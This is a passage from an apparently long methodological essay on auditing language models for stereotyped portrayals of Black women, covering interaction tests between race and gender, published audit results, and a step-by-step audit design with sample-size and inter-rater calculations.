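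The claim that generated praise leads people to expect more of Black women is plausible but untested. A fairly simple experiment could test it. One group would read ten stories about resilient Black women, and another would read ten about Black women in everyday situations, such as gardening or missing a train. A week later, both groups would decide how much overtime to give a Black colleague, or how much pain relief a Black patient needs.

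Some harm wouldn't depend on readers' beliefs. If a Black accountant asks for a professional biography and gets a paragraph about overcoming adversity, while a White colleague gets one about tax law, the model has served her worse even if nobody else reads it.

### Women who value strength

Many Black women are proud of being strong, and it would be presumptuous to treat that pride as a symptom. One mother interviewed by Omowale and colleagues had been a regional director in food management, an industry run mostly by men. She said she had to work ten times harder than others to get there, and that she did. Another said of being tough and strong, "that's who I am". Despite their findings about older teenagers, Chen and colleagues don't think health programmes should simply try to reduce girls' determination or their wish to help others.

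The second mother also said she was strong because there was "no place in this world for a crying, black lady" and tears were a luxury. Her pride is sincere, but she describes having no choice about being strong. So the fact that women value the ideal doesn't show that it's harmless.

The pride some Black women take in being portrayed as strong is not a reason for a model to portray them that way when nobody asked. A model that stopped doing so could still write a poem about a grandmother's endurance for a Black woman who wanted one.

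### Portrayals without a race

If racial detail leads to stereotypes, a developer could tell the model to leave race out. Wang and colleagues tried something like this after their audit of AI companions. They interviewed 12 Americans who used chatbots for company, and had each chat with two versions of a companion built on GPT-5-nano. The participants chose the companion's race and gender. One version had instructions to act out the chosen race and bring it up naturally. The other had instructions to have no race and to avoid implying one, even if asked. The participants didn't know which version they were talking to.

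All but a few participants preferred the companion with no race. They called the other companion's remarks about its background "forced" or disorienting. Some thought the companion with no race was better at playing the race they had chosen, so they must have supplied the racial character themselves. One participant disliked having no cultural detail and wanted subtler detail instead.

None of the 12 interview participants was a Black woman. Three of the four women were Asian and the fourth was Hispanic or Latino, and all five Black participants, including one who was also White, were men. We therefore can't learn from the interviews how Black women want models to portray them, but we can learn a little about what other people expect. One of the Asian women said she wanted a female companion to be "more emotional, more resilient, and compassionate", and wasn't sure what she expected from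 its race, so she, at least, associated resilience with women in general.

The conversations were also unusual. In early trials, participants role-played everyday scenes such as meeting at a party, and race hardly mattered. The researchers then switched to opening questions based on the aggression and submissiveness questionnaires, including one about using violence to defend one's rights. A companion that mentions its race when answering that question may well sound forced, but the same companion might be pleasant to talk to about everyday topics such as dinner.

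Wang and colleagues don't conclude that companions should have no race. A model that behaves the same way whatever race it is playing will usually behave like the dominant group and use that group's standard English. A Black woman who wanted a companion with a background like her own would get a character with no particular background, who in practice would often seem White. They also warn that user satisfaction is a poor test, because a portrayal can please the user and still misrepresent the people it is supposed to resemble.

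### Identical treatment or fitting variation

Two ideas of fairness underlie this dispute. Lucy, Blodgett and colleagues (2023), in *"One-Size-Fits-All"?*, call them invariance, which means treating social groups identically, and adaptation, varying the treatment to fit the group. They studied older systems that suggest replies to messages, changing one feature of a message at a time. The features were names, words such as "Mom", countries, African American English and informal spelling. They then asked people which replies they thought appropriate.

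People who favoured adaptation pointed to cultural differences and social norms, or thought a reply should match the way the sender writes. Those who favoured identical treatment worried about false assumptions, doubted that a machine could adapt well, considered adaptation unnecessary, or thought there was one correct way to write. Lucy and colleagues don't say which side is right, but they note that identical treatment can alienate people and make everyone's language more alike, while adaptation can turn into stereotyping.

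Strict identical treatment would require a model to describe Black women and White women as resilient equally often. It would also require the model to describe their hair the same way, which is absurd. Allowing descriptions to adapt to the group would permit "coils" and "braids", but it could also be used to justify giving every Black heroine a life of struggle, on the grounds that racism is real.

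A sensible compromise is to let a detail vary when the person's race gives a reason for it in that particular text. Race is a good reason to describe a Black woman's hair differently, but not to make her morning routine a triumph over adversity, since being Black doesn't change tasks like making coffee. Stories about things that race does affect are harder to judge. If a model gave Black and White women the same plot in a story about looking for office work in Alabama in 1950, it would have to leave out segregation, which many readers would rightly call erasure.

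## Testing whether race and gender combine or merely add up

Auditors who report that a model treats Black women differently have to say what the comparison is. They could compare Black women with White men, Black men, or women of other races. They could also compare the model's treatment of Black women with what they would expect from adding together the separate effects of race and gender. Each comparison answers a different question, and a model can do badly on one and well on another.

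### Three questions

Suppose an auditor scores a model's stories for some trait and averages the scores for White men, Black men, White women and Black women. The simplest test is to compare the average for Black women with that of a reference group, usually White men. A difference between the two may come from race alone, from gender alone or from both.

The auditor could also test whether the model treats Black women worse than both Black men and White women, who each share only one of the two identities. Many audits use this test, perhaps because it seems to capture the idea that two disadvantages are worse than one.

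The third question is whether the result for Black women departs from the additive prediction. The prediction starts from White men, then adds the difference that race makes among men and the difference that gender makes among White people. With *B* and *W* for Black and White, and *m* and *w* for men and women, this comes to

$$\text{prediction}_{Bw}=\bar y_{Bm}+\bar y_{Ww}-\bar y_{Wm}$$

The interaction is the actual average minus the prediction:

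$$I=\bar y_{Bw}-\bar y_{Bm}-\bar y_{Ww}+\bar y_{Wm}=(\bar y_{Bw}-\bar y_{Ww})-(\bar y_{Bm}-\bar y_{Wm})$$

The second version of the formula is often easier to interpret. It subtracts the racial gap among men from the racial gap among women.

Suppose a model writes about overcoming hardship in 10 per cent of its stories about White men, 30 per cent of those about Black men, 20 per cent of those about White women and 40 per cent of those about Black women. The figure for Black women is the highest of the four, but it equals the additive prediction of 30 + 20 − 10 = 40, so the interaction is zero. Race adds 20 points for both men and women. If the figure for Black women were 60 per cent, the interaction would be 20 points.

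### The companion audit in numbers

Wang and colleagues published the figures needed for this calculation in their audit of AI companions, in which three models answered an aggression questionnaire in character. The table uses a White man of the same age and income as its zero point.

| Aggression score | GPT-5-nano | Ministral-14B | Qwen 3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black man | 1.06 | 21.32 | 7.66 |
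| White woman | −12.22 | −3.34 | −7.44 |
| Black woman, additive prediction | −11.16 | 17.98 | 0.22 |
| Black woman, actual | −6.16 | 16.90 | 2.84 |
| Interaction | 5.00 | −1.08 | 2.62 |
| Black woman minus White woman | 6.06 | 20.24 | 10.28 |

For GPT-5-nano, adding the separate effects of race and gender gives a Black woman an expected aggression score 11.16 points below a White man's. Her actual score is only 6.16 points below his, which makes it 5 points higher than expected. The "worse than each alone" rule does not detect this gap because she still scores lower than a Black man.

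The coefficient labelled "Black" also misses the racial gap among women, because it compares only Black and White men, who differ by about a point. Black women score about 6 points higher on aggression than White women, even though the model seemed to show no racial gap. Wang and colleagues did not report a test of the gap among women, but it is unlikely to be due to chance, because the interaction among the four groups was significant (p < 0.05) and a difference between two groups is easier to estimate.

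GPT-5-nano's submissiveness scores fit the same pattern. The additive prediction puts a Black woman 3.31 points above a White man, but she scores only 0.25 above him and nearly 4 points below a White woman. The Sapphire stereotype would produce this combination of higher aggression and lower submissiveness than predicted.

However, the evidence for the Sapphire is weaker than it looks. Asian, Hispanic and Indigenous women also scored higher on aggression than predicted, by between 4.96 and 6.76 points. An interaction compares Black women, Black men, White women and White men, and can't show which group is responsible for the difference. GPT-5-nano may make Black women 5 points too aggressive, or it may make White women 5 points too mild. The second explanation is simpler, since women of every other race also scored above prediction by similar amounts. All four interactions also depend on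 the same White personas, so if the average for White women were low by chance, all four would rise. When Wang and colleagues tested the four together, the result for aggression was marginal (p = 0.066) and the result for submissiveness was not significant.

In Ministral-14B, by contrast, a Black woman scores 16.90 points above a White man and about 20 above a White woman. Adding the separate effects of race and gender predicts a gap of 17.98 points with the White man. The observed gap is about one point smaller, a difference that is not reliable. A strong stereotype can therefore be purely additive, and an auditor who looked only for interactions would have passed the model with the largest racial gap of the three.

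The joint test could also be misleading for Ministral, where the result was highly significant (p < 0.001) mainly because Hispanic women scored 7.38 points below their additive prediction.

### When two ordinary biases look like an interaction

The "worse than each alone" rule can miss an interaction, as it did with GPT-5-nano. It can also report one that doesn't exist. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, November 2026) showed how often this happens. It counts Tan and Celis's 2019 study, which tested for the Angry Black Woman stereotype, among the audits that used a version of the rule.

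Their example is a model that rates imaginary Indians for anxiety and depression. Compared with a Hindu man, a Hindu woman gets 3 more points for anxiety, and a Muslim man gets 4 more for depression. A Muslim woman gets both increases, so her distance from the Hindu man is the square root of 3² + 4², or 5. This is greater than the distance for either identity alone, so the rule flags her even though the two effects have only added up.

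The proof that this happens generally takes a few lines. When a model rates people on several traits, the effect of an identity is like an arrow. Its direction shows which traits change, and its length shows by how much. Call the two arrows *u* and *v*, where *u* is at least as long as *v*. If nothing interacts, the combined effect is *u* + *v*, and the rule flags the combination whenever *u* + *v* is longer than *u*. Comparing the squared lengths gives

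$$\lVert u+v\rVert^2-\lVert u\rVert^2=\lVert v\rVert^2+2\,u\cdot v$$

The product *u*·*v* is positive if the arrows point in similar directions, zero if they are at right angles and negative if they point in opposing directions. The right-hand side is therefore positive unless the effects oppose each other so strongly that *u*·*v* is −½‖*v*‖² or less. In the example, the arrows are at right angles, so the formula gives 25 − 16 = 9 + 0. If the arrows are of equal length, the rule flags every combination in which they are less than 120 degrees apart.

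This also explains why the rule did not detect GPT-5-nano's interaction. In that model, the effect of race on aggression was slightly positive and the effect of gender was strongly negative, so the two partly cancelled out.

Rahul and colleagues replace the rule with a measure of how far a combination is from its additive prediction. They fit a regression that gives every identity its own effect but has no terms for combinations. The part of a persona's scores that the regression can't explain is called the residual. They average the residuals of all *n* personas with a given combination and take the length of the result:

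$$\delta=\left\lVert\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(y_i-\hat y_i)\right\rVert$$

Here *y* is a persona's actual scores and *ŷ* is its predicted scores. With one trait and equal numbers in the four race-and-gender groups, δ is a quarter of the size of the interaction *I*, so δ is zero exactly when *I* is zero. They differ in size because the prediction for δ starts from the overall average, while the prediction for *I* starts from White men.

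Random variation makes δ larger than zero even if race and gender don't interact, so the researchers had to work out how large chance alone could make it. One common approach, shuffling the identity labels among the personas, removes every effect of identity, including the separate effects of race and gender. A combination whose race and gender biases merely add up then looks exceptional beside the shuffled data.

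Their own test keeps the ordinary effects by leaving each persona's predicted scores unchanged. It randomly flips the sign of the persona's residual and adds it back to those scores. If a combination has an interaction, its personas' residuals tend in the same direction, and the random flips cancel that tendency. The researchers repeat this 2,000 times, recalculating δ for every combination each time, and put the results on a common scale. They flag a combination only if it scores higher than the top combination in 95 per cent of the flipped datasets. This guards against the false alarms that come from testing hundreds of combinations.

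The methods were tested on 150 datasets built from real models' answers, with the ordinary effects kept and every interaction removed. With shuffled labels, the old rule flagged an average of 66.1 of the 738 combinations in each dataset, all wrongly. The new method flagged an average of 0.09, or about one combination in every 11 datasets.

The researchers then planted interactions of known size. The new method found 84 per cent of them, compared with 32 per cent for the old rule, even when the researchers paired the old rule with their better significance test.

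The old rule did worst when the interaction changed the scores at right angles to the two ordinary effects. It found none of the smaller interactions of this kind, while the new method found 53 per cent. When the interaction pointed the same way as the ordinary effects, the old rule did slightly better than the new method, with 43 per cent against 38. The right-angle case is the important one for the archetypes because they can involve a trait that neither identity affects by itself. This would happen if a model made Black characters poorer and female characters gentler, but made only Black women sexually available.

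The 84 per cent figure probably overstates how well the new method works, because the planted pattern copied combinations that the method had already flagged in real models. An ordinary regression with standard errors that allow for uneven noise, testing an interaction for each outcome, found 76 per cent with about as few false alarms. An auditor interested only in Black women and a few outcomes might therefore do well with standard tools.

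Rounding questionnaire answers to whole numbers can also create an interaction. Suppose a persona's underlying score is 2.2 and each of two identities adds 0.2. Either identity alone gives 2.4, which rounds to 2, but both together give 2.6, which rounds to 3. With rounded answers, the new method raised a false flag in 20 per cent of datasets, against a target of 5 per cent. The rate rises to 40 per cent if flags that rounding explains also count as false. The companion audit also used whole-number ratings, so rounding could have produced some of the 5-point interaction in GPT-5-nano.

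The researchers applied both methods to 13 open models. Each model answered 82 questionnaire items about 10,000 invented Indians who varied in gender identity, age, sexual orientation, class, religion and caste. The new method flagged 3.0 per cent of the combinations on average and the old rule 7.1 per cent. Only about nine combinations per model were on both lists, so the old rule missed some that the new method flagged.

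The most consistent interactions were between gender identity and sexual orientation, but they were small. On an anxiety scale from 0 to 21, a typical model gave a queer transgender person a score 0.28 points lower than expected from adding the separate effects of the two labels. In most models, this effect weakened or disappeared when the researchers reworded the prompts. In the five models they retested with new personas, only about half of the flagged combinations were flagged again.

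The main test also missed an interaction between caste and class, because too few personas shared each combination of the two. The researchers then took individual descriptions and changed only those two labels, making four versions of each person. In 12 of the 13 models, caste and class showed a larger interaction than two other labels, which were chosen for comparison because they were unlikely to interact.

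These results don't show how models portray Black women, because the personas are Indian and race is not one of their attributes. But the same arithmetic applies to any pair of identities, and so does the risk of mistaking two biases that merely add up for an interaction.

### Models that drop an identity

An interaction can also arise because a model ignores part of the prompt. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) asked eight models to predict how Americans with one, two or three given characteristics would answer survey questions, then compared the predictions with real people's answers in Pew surveys from 2017 to 2021.

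The real answers were close to additive, meaning that a group such as Black Republicans differs from the general public by roughly the difference for Black people plus the difference for Republicans.

The models seldom combined two identities by adding their effects. If a model uses both race and party, its errors about Black Republicans should resemble the sum of its errors about Black people and its errors about Republicans. In 75 to 82 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model, the errors were closer to those for one of the two identities than to the sum.

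A percentage like this is hard to interpret without knowing what a model that added perfectly would score. Rennard and Xypolopoulos estimated that GPT-4o-mini would have scored 40 per cent if it always combined the identities and 84 per cent if it always dropped one. It actually scored 78 per cent. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, which the researchers tested on fewer questions, scored 79 and 78 per cent.

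The models tended to drop race and religion when these identities should have mattered most. GPT-4o-mini did this with minority identities, including Black, but kept "White" more often than the survey data justified.

Suppose the word "Black" in "Black woman" had no effect on a model's output, so that it portrayed Black and White women identically, but it scored Black men 21 points higher than White men for aggression. The formula would produce an interaction of −21, even though the model had no distinct portrayal of Black women. An auditor would need all four averages to interpret that number. Ministral's companion scores show no sign of this problem, since its racial gap is almost as large among women as among men. The models may also drop race less readily in stories, because writing a character is a different task from predicting survey answers.

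### Rereading the Marked Personas lists

Cheng and colleagues wrote that their double test, against White people's personas and against men's, accounts for patterns that "uniquely arise" where identities meet. But the test addresses only the first of the three questions, once for each reference group. In the invented example about hardship, the 40 per cent for Black women is well above the averages for White people (15 per cent) and men (20 per cent), even though there is no interaction between race and gender.

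The published lists suggest that this is a real problem. GPT-4's list for Black women has 18 words, and 17 of them are also on its list for all Black people or its list for all women. "Strength", "resilience", "crown" and the words for hair are on the list for Black people, "grace" is on the list for women, and "beautiful" is on both. The exception is "prints", presumably the kind on fabric. GPT-3.5's lists overlap too. "Strength" and "resilient" distinguish its Black personas as a whole, and "resilient" also distinguishes its personas of women.

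The overlap doesn't prove that the portrayal is additive, because a third of the Black personas are Black women. If GPT-4 had used "resilience" only for them, the word might still have appeared on the list for all Black personas. GPT-3.5's list for Black personas includes "her", which almost certainly didn't come from the personas of men.

The study's count of personas that mention resilience is some evidence of an interaction. Its chart merges the groups below 10 per cent. If Black men and White women were both among them, the additive prediction for Black women would be below 20 per cent, and any figure above that would mean an interaction. But in the newer models that Lutz and colleagues tested, "resilience" also distinguished Black men, which suggests an effect of race.

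Cheng and colleagues published their personas, so anyone could check for an interaction between race and gender by counting how many personas in each of the four groups mention resilience. With 90 personas per group from each model, a small interaction would be hard to distinguish from chance.

Whether race and gender interact could also depend on the scale. Suppose 10 per cent of White men's personas mention resilience, compared with 20 per cent of Black men's, 20 per cent of White women's and 40 per cent of Black women's. The additive prediction for Black women is 30 per cent, so there is an interaction of 10 points. But race doubles the figure for both men and women, so there is no interaction on a multiplicative scale.

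Bauer, Churchill and colleagues (2021), in *Intersectionality in quantitative research*, consider the additive scale more useful for judging effects on public health. It also suits an audit, because results are expressed as numbers of cases. In this example, 1,000 personas of Black women would include 100 more about resilience than expected from adding the separate effects of race and gender. Only nine of the 123 studies in the review that tested interactions on a multiplicative scale also calculated the additive result.

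### What an interaction leaves out

In the 1989 article that introduced intersectionality, Crenshaw wrote that Black women's experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism". Rahul and colleagues quote this to explain why they test whether the combined effect of race and gender differs from the sum of their separate effects, though they call their definition a working one. A study that found no interaction would count against Crenshaw's sentence if it were a statistical hypothesis.

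Many scholars of intersectionality reject that reading. Bauer and colleagues, who reviewed 707 quantitative papers published up to May 2020, describe intersectionality as a framework for studying how systems of power such as racism and sexism jointly shape people's lives. They write that it "structures the question, rather than hypothesizing the answer", so it does not predict that people with several marginalised identities always fare worst. The review found that more than a quarter of the papers with original data never defined intersectionality, and about one in six included characteristics with no clear connection to social power.

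On this view, finding no interaction doesn't refute anything. *Understanding unequal ageing* gives the example of a working-class Black woman of 55, who is typically in much worse health than a middle-class White man of 25. Differences of this kind are mostly additive, but they are no less unjust for that. But Bauer and colleagues object to studies that fit only additive effects, because such a model can't show whether the combined effect differs from the sum. Rahul and colleagues avoid this problem by using the additive model only as a baseline.

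Some scholars object to dividing misogynoir into parts. *Untangling Synergistic Effects of Intersecting Social Identities with Partial Information Decomposition* describes it as an experience that can't be reduced to its components. When a colleague calls a Black woman angry, she does not hear separate remarks about her race and her gender.

The same paper quotes a well-known phrase from Black feminist scholarship, "All the Women Are White; All the Blacks Are Men". The companion audit's regression table follows nearly the same pattern. Because White men are the reference group, the "woman" row describes White women, the "Black" row describes Black men, and Black women appear only in the interaction term, as a correction to the sum of the other two rows. A different reference group would change whom the labels describe but not the size of the interaction, so publishing the averages for all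 four groups is clearer.

An interaction also doesn't show what happens after the model writes its text. Five points of aggression on a questionnaire count the same for everyone, but readers may admire a combative White man for his confidence and think a Black woman who behaves the same way has a bad temper. Rahul and colleagues accept this limit, saying that their method measures what models attribute to people and that an audit has to judge harm separately. Rennard and Xypolopoulos likewise say that their test "neither captures nor contradicts" the account of intersectionality as structure and experience.

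These objections are persuasive about the theory, but testing for an interaction is still useful in an audit because it shows whether separate tests of race and gender would have been enough. Separate tests would have been enough for Ministral's aggression scores, but not for GPT-5-nano's.

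## Designing an audit that would find the archetypes

A test for interactions is only as reliable as its labels. Before running one, auditors have to decide what to ask the model and which of its answers contain a Mammy or a Strong Black Woman. They can do this in seven steps, each of which guards against a mistake that earlier studies made or narrowly avoided.

### Step 1: Write a codebook

A codebook lists the traits that readers should look for in a text, with examples, so that they all label the same text the same way. A list written without careful thought will contain only the best-known insults. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025) used GPT-4o to check responses for ten stereotypes of Black people. The ten included the angry Black person, hypersexualization and the welfare queen, but not the Strong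 Black Woman, so GPT-4o could have found nothing to label in a story about a tireless Black woman.

Readers disagree about what counts as a Strong Black Woman, so adding the missing name would not be enough. It helps to break each archetype into traits that a reader can point to, and to include near misses, which resemble the archetype but lack an essential trait. The examples in this table are invented.

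| Figure | Traits to mark | Counts | Near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Black Woman | Endures hardship; hides distress; gets no help; puts others first | "Renee worked a double shift the day after the funeral, and her sons never knew she was grieving." | "Renee went back to work after the funeral, but she cried in the car and let her sister take the boys for a week." |
| Mammy | Devoted to people who rank above her; content; has no life of her own | "Whatever crisis hit the partners, Gloria had tea ready and never seemed to want anything herself." | "Gloria kept the partners organised, left at five and was suing them over her pension." |
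| Jezebel | Sexual detail that the task did not call for; available to any man | In a story about a mortgage: "Tasha leaned over the desk, and the loan officer forgot his question." | In a love story: "On their third date, Tasha kissed him." |
| Sapphire | Anger that the story treats as bad temper; belittles a man | "Yvonne had called the waiter an idiot before she sat down." | "Yvonne told the waiter he had charged her twice, and he apologised." |

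Both versions of Renee are strong, but only the second can show grief and accept help. Readers should mark each trait separately, since the health studies linked worse outcomes more consistently to suppressed emotion than to ambition. An analyst can then report how often a model's heroines endure hardship and how often they also hide how it affects them.

A codebook based on Black feminist scholarship can catch stereotypes that a word list would miss. The University of Maryland's *UMD Researcher Works to Analyze and Reduce Stereotypes of Black Girls* describes how Jennifer Turner, a professor of literacy education, and her niece Amani Danridge-Boston asked ChatGPT for pictures of a Black girl at a crossroads, where the roads stood for different forms of oppression. They examined each picture using a framework that covers clothing, facial expression, the girl's size, and how much agency she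 seems to have. Early pictures showed young women partly or wholly undressed, which the researchers linked to the Jezebel. After they specified clothes, ChatGPT put several women in dresses made of the same coloured lines as the roads. The researchers read these women as wearing their oppression, which they linked to the Strong Black Woman.

Another viewer might see only a matching colour scheme, and the researchers had asked for a picture about oppression. They also rewrote their prompts over four rounds to get a better picture, so their work can't show how often ChatGPT produces either figure. But it shows that an archetype can appear in a detail nobody had thought to list. The codebook should therefore let readers describe patterns it doesn't mention. The auditor can add useful patterns after a trial round, but should finalize the list before collecting the main results, to avoid choosing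 traits that happen to produce a gap.

The four figures are also American, and they may be the wrong ones to look for elsewhere. *SAFARI* surveyed 410 people in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa about stereotypes common in their own countries. The answers included beliefs that Igbo or Kikuyu people love money and that the Ewe practise witchcraft. The Swahili part of the collection shared only four identity terms with an earlier multilingual dataset and added 168 new ones. An auditor who checked a model's output about Nigerian women only for the Mammy and the Sapphire might find neither and wrongly conclude that the model treats these women fairly.

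Local interviewers collected the stereotypes by phone in people's own languages, which made it possible to include those with little internet access. Each person also rated how offensive and how common a stereotype was. The interviewers noticed that stereotypes often became less offensive when translated into English, so a codebook for another country should start in the languages people use there.

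### Step 2: Vary how the model learns who the person is

A model may produce more stereotypes when a name or dialect implies that someone is a Black woman than when the prompt says so, as GPT-4o did in the tests on Black girls. Each task should therefore come in four versions. The first states the person's race and gender, the second gives only a name, and the third comes from a user who writes in African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The fourth gives no clue to race or gender, which shows whom the model writes about by default and whether Black women appear at all.

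An audit can isolate the effect of a label by comparing a model's outputs with and without it. *Whose Story Gets Told?* had models summarise the same life-story interviews with and without a sentence giving the speaker's race and gender. Llama-3.2-3B named perseverance as one of the speaker's core values less often when the added sentence identified her as a Black woman. Only the label had changed, so it caused the drop, which runs opposite to the Strong Black Woman stereotype.

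Before the audit, the auditor should ask people what race and social class each name suggests to them. The audit should use several names for each group, or an effect peculiar to one name could be mistaken for an effect of race. People who speak the dialect should write the dialect messages. *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities* criticises a study of financial advice whose supposed AAVE included "I be makin' a purchase of $1000 usin' i's credit card". A model's reaction to that sentence reveals little about how it treats people who use AAVE, and the sentence mocks them. Dialect doesn't reveal gender, so the messages also need a natural clue, such as a user mentioning that she is somebody's mother.

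### Step 3: Use tasks that people bring to a chatbot

Questionnaires and requests to "describe a Black woman" are poor guides to what a model writes for ordinary users, though they are convenient. Four kinds of task would cover much more of that writing.

Any of the archetypes can appear in a story. Reference letters can show whether a model praises a Black accountant for her dedication and a White one for her judgement when both have the same record. Long conversations with a companion character can show whether she stays even-tempered, or becomes a scold or a comforter as soon as the user describes her as Black.

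Advice may be the most revealing, because the model can treat a woman as strong without describing her. Suppose a user writes that her mother died last month, that she is covering two colleagues' shifts and that she can't sleep. The auditor would count how often the model suggests asking for leave, seeing a doctor or letting a friend help, and how often it mainly tells her she can get through this. If Black women get the second kind of answer more often, the model is applying the Strong Black Woman stereotype, even though no single answer would look like a stereotype.

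An auditor who chooses every task by hand tends to look where stereotypes seem likely. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, reduced this problem by starting from the American Time Use Survey, which classifies people's daily activities. They had GPT-5.4 turn activities into small decisions, such as whether to give a feverish child medicine or call a nurse. GPT-5.4 then made each decision as 20 personas from every group.

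They found 506 cases in which the choices differed significantly by race, gender identity or politics, across all 17 areas of daily life. When they repeated 306 of these on two recent models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, the groups came out in the same order more than 92 per cent of the time. But they tested race and gender separately and left combinations to future work, so they have no results for Black women.

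### Step 4: Match the prompts

The prompts for different groups should be identical apart from the identity cue. If only the Black accountant's prompt mentions night school, that detail could explain why the model writes about perseverance only in response to that prompt. Testing at least Black women, Black men, White women and White men lets auditors calculate the interaction between race and gender. Adding Asian and Latina women helps to show whether an unusual result is specific to Black women or comes from the White comparison group.

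Even identical prompts can reveal what an audit is testing. Alexander and colleagues dropped a scenario that offered a choice between "exploring international foods" and "browsing local products" because the wording could link race with foreignness. They also had two researchers read each scenario and guess which characteristic it was meant to test. The team reviewed the 40 scenarios for which both guessed correctly and removed 26.

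In an audit for the Strong Black Woman, a request for "an inspiring story about a single mother" invites hardship whoever the heroine is, so the model might give every group the same struggle and appear fair. Prompts about baking a cake or missing a train are better because they give the model no reason to bring up hardship.

The auditor should run each prompt in a new conversation, using an account with no history, because ChatGPT changed a story when it had information about the user. The auditor should also record the date, the exact model, its settings and any hidden instructions, so that readers can later tell whether a new result reflects a new model.

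### How many texts to collect

Too few texts can make a biased model look fair. Suppose the auditor wants to compare how often stories about two groups contain the Strong Black Woman. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gap at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of texts needed from each group is roughly

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

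where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true rates. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. If the rates are 10 and 20 per cent, the terms in square brackets are 0.09 and 0.16, and *n* is 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196. About 200 stories per group would therefore do. Rates closer to 50 per cent vary more, so the same 10-point gap between 15 and 25 per cent needs about 250.

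An interaction needs more, because it combines the random error of four averages instead of two:

$$n=\frac{7.84\,\sum_{g=1}^{4}p_g(1-p_g)}{I^2}$$

If the figure appears in 12.5 per cent of stories about White men, Black men and White women, and in 22.5 per cent of those about Black women, the interaction *I* is 10 points. *n* is then 394, so the audit would need about 400 stories in each of the four groups. Detecting an interaction half that size would take about four times as many.

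These numbers hold only if each story is independent evidence. A hundred answers to the same prompt are not independent, because a single odd prompt could produce the whole gap. Forty prompts with ten answers each are therefore much better than four prompts with a hundred each, and the analysis should account for differences between prompts.

Four tasks and three kinds of identity cue make 12 combinations, and 1,600 stories or letters for each comes to 19,200 texts, not counting those with no cue. Checking four archetypes in each combination would also mean 48 tests, of which two or three would probably be significant by chance even in a fair model, so it is sensible to choose one or two main comparisons in advance and treat the rest as leads. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that they instead searched for differences, retried scenarios that showed none and did not correct for the retries.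 Their 506 cases are therefore useful for deciding where to look, but not for estimating how common bias is.

### Step 5: Have Black women and scholars label a sample

The choice of readers can decide what an audit finds. Alexander and colleagues paid 500 American adults to choose which of two cases from the study deserved a bias review more. Participants were good at noticing sameness and prioritized cases in which every persona in a group had made the same choice. One participant asked why the Black personas were less willing to accept wrongdoing, a trait that the researchers labelled "confrontational" and that fits the Sapphire stereotype.

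However, participants sometimes accepted a stereotype because they believed it. In one case, female personas were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women look scared, while another thought it "definitely fits". People who saw the same pair of cases agreed on which was more important only 52.9 per cent of the time, barely more often than chance. Participants like these could easily approve of a portrayal of a Black woman who never complains, because she seems both admirable and realistic.

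Black women are more likely to recognise what is wrong with a female character the model writes, and scholars of the archetypes will know their older versions. Members of each group will sometimes disagree, so the audit needs several readers and should publish their disagreements instead of settling them by majority vote. The readers should also help write the codebook. Of the 91 studies that *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities* reviewed, 14 involved Black communities directly, but only three treated their members as sources of knowledge.

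Readers' expectations can also bias what they notice. Someone looking for the Strong Black Woman may notice resilience more readily if they know the heroine is Black. One remedy is to hide names and racial details while readers mark individual traits, then show them the full text and ask about the archetype. The second reading is necessary because identifying a Mammy, for example, requires knowing that a Black woman is raising a white family's children.

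The auditor should then report how well the readers agreed. A simple percentage is misleading for uncommon traits, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of texts on which two readers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose each reader marks 30 of 200 stories as containing the Mammy, and they have 20 of those stories in common. They agree on 180 stories, or 90 per cent. But two people who each marked 15 per cent of stories at random would agree 74.5 per cent of the time, so kappa is only (0.90 − 0.745) / 0.255, or about 0.61.

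Even trained readers find this hard. In *Whose Story Gets Told?*, three psychology researchers read eight interviews in full and rated the models' summaries for accuracy, warmth, competence and stereotypes. Their agreement averaged a kappa of 0.44. They reported racial stereotypes in 8 to 21 per cent of the summaries of Black people's interviews, depending on the model, and in none of the summaries of White people's. Eight interviews were too few to give separate results for Black women.

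The readers' comments were at least as useful as their scores. They noticed that summaries left out painful events. One omitted a brother's death, and another omitted sexual abuse that a woman had described at length. Counting admiring words can't detect these omissions, which could make a real woman look like the Strong Black Woman stereotype. The researchers also had to discard two questions because the readers had thought the summaries covered more of each interview than they did. A short trial with a few texts might have revealed this misunderstanding.

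### Step 6: Check a judge model against the readers

People can't carefully read all 19,200 texts, so a judge model will have to label most of them. It can apply the codebook quickly and cheaply, but it may have the same stereotypes it is meant to detect. The life-story researchers avoided using one language model to assess another because they feared compounding errors. An auditor who does use a judge model should at least choose one from a different developer than the model under test.

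The auditor then sets aside some of the texts that people have labelled, finishes adjusting the judge's instructions on the others, and compares the judge's answers on the set-aside texts with the human labels. The measures that matter are sensitivity, which is the share of texts with the archetype that the judge flags, and the false positive rate, which is the share of texts without it that the judge flags. Overall accuracy is a poor measure for an uncommon archetype, since a judge that always answered "no" would score well.

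A judge's ordinary mistakes make gaps between groups look smaller. If the judge has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a false positive rate of 5 per cent, true rates of 10 and 20 per cent will be measured as 12.5 and 20 per cent. Detecting the smaller gap takes about 375 texts per group instead of 200.

Mistakes that depend on race are worse, because they can create a gap. Suppose 15 per cent of stories about both Black and White women contain the Strong Black Woman, and the judge's sensitivity is 80 per cent for both. If it wrongly marks 5 per cent of the other stories about White women and 15 per cent of those about Black women, it will report rates of 16 and 25 per cent. A fair model would seem to have a bias of more than 8 points. The auditor must therefore measure the errors separately for each group, and can then correct each rate:

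$$\text{true rate}\approx\frac{\text{reported rate}-\text{false positive rate}}{\text{sensitivity}-\text{false positive rate}}$$

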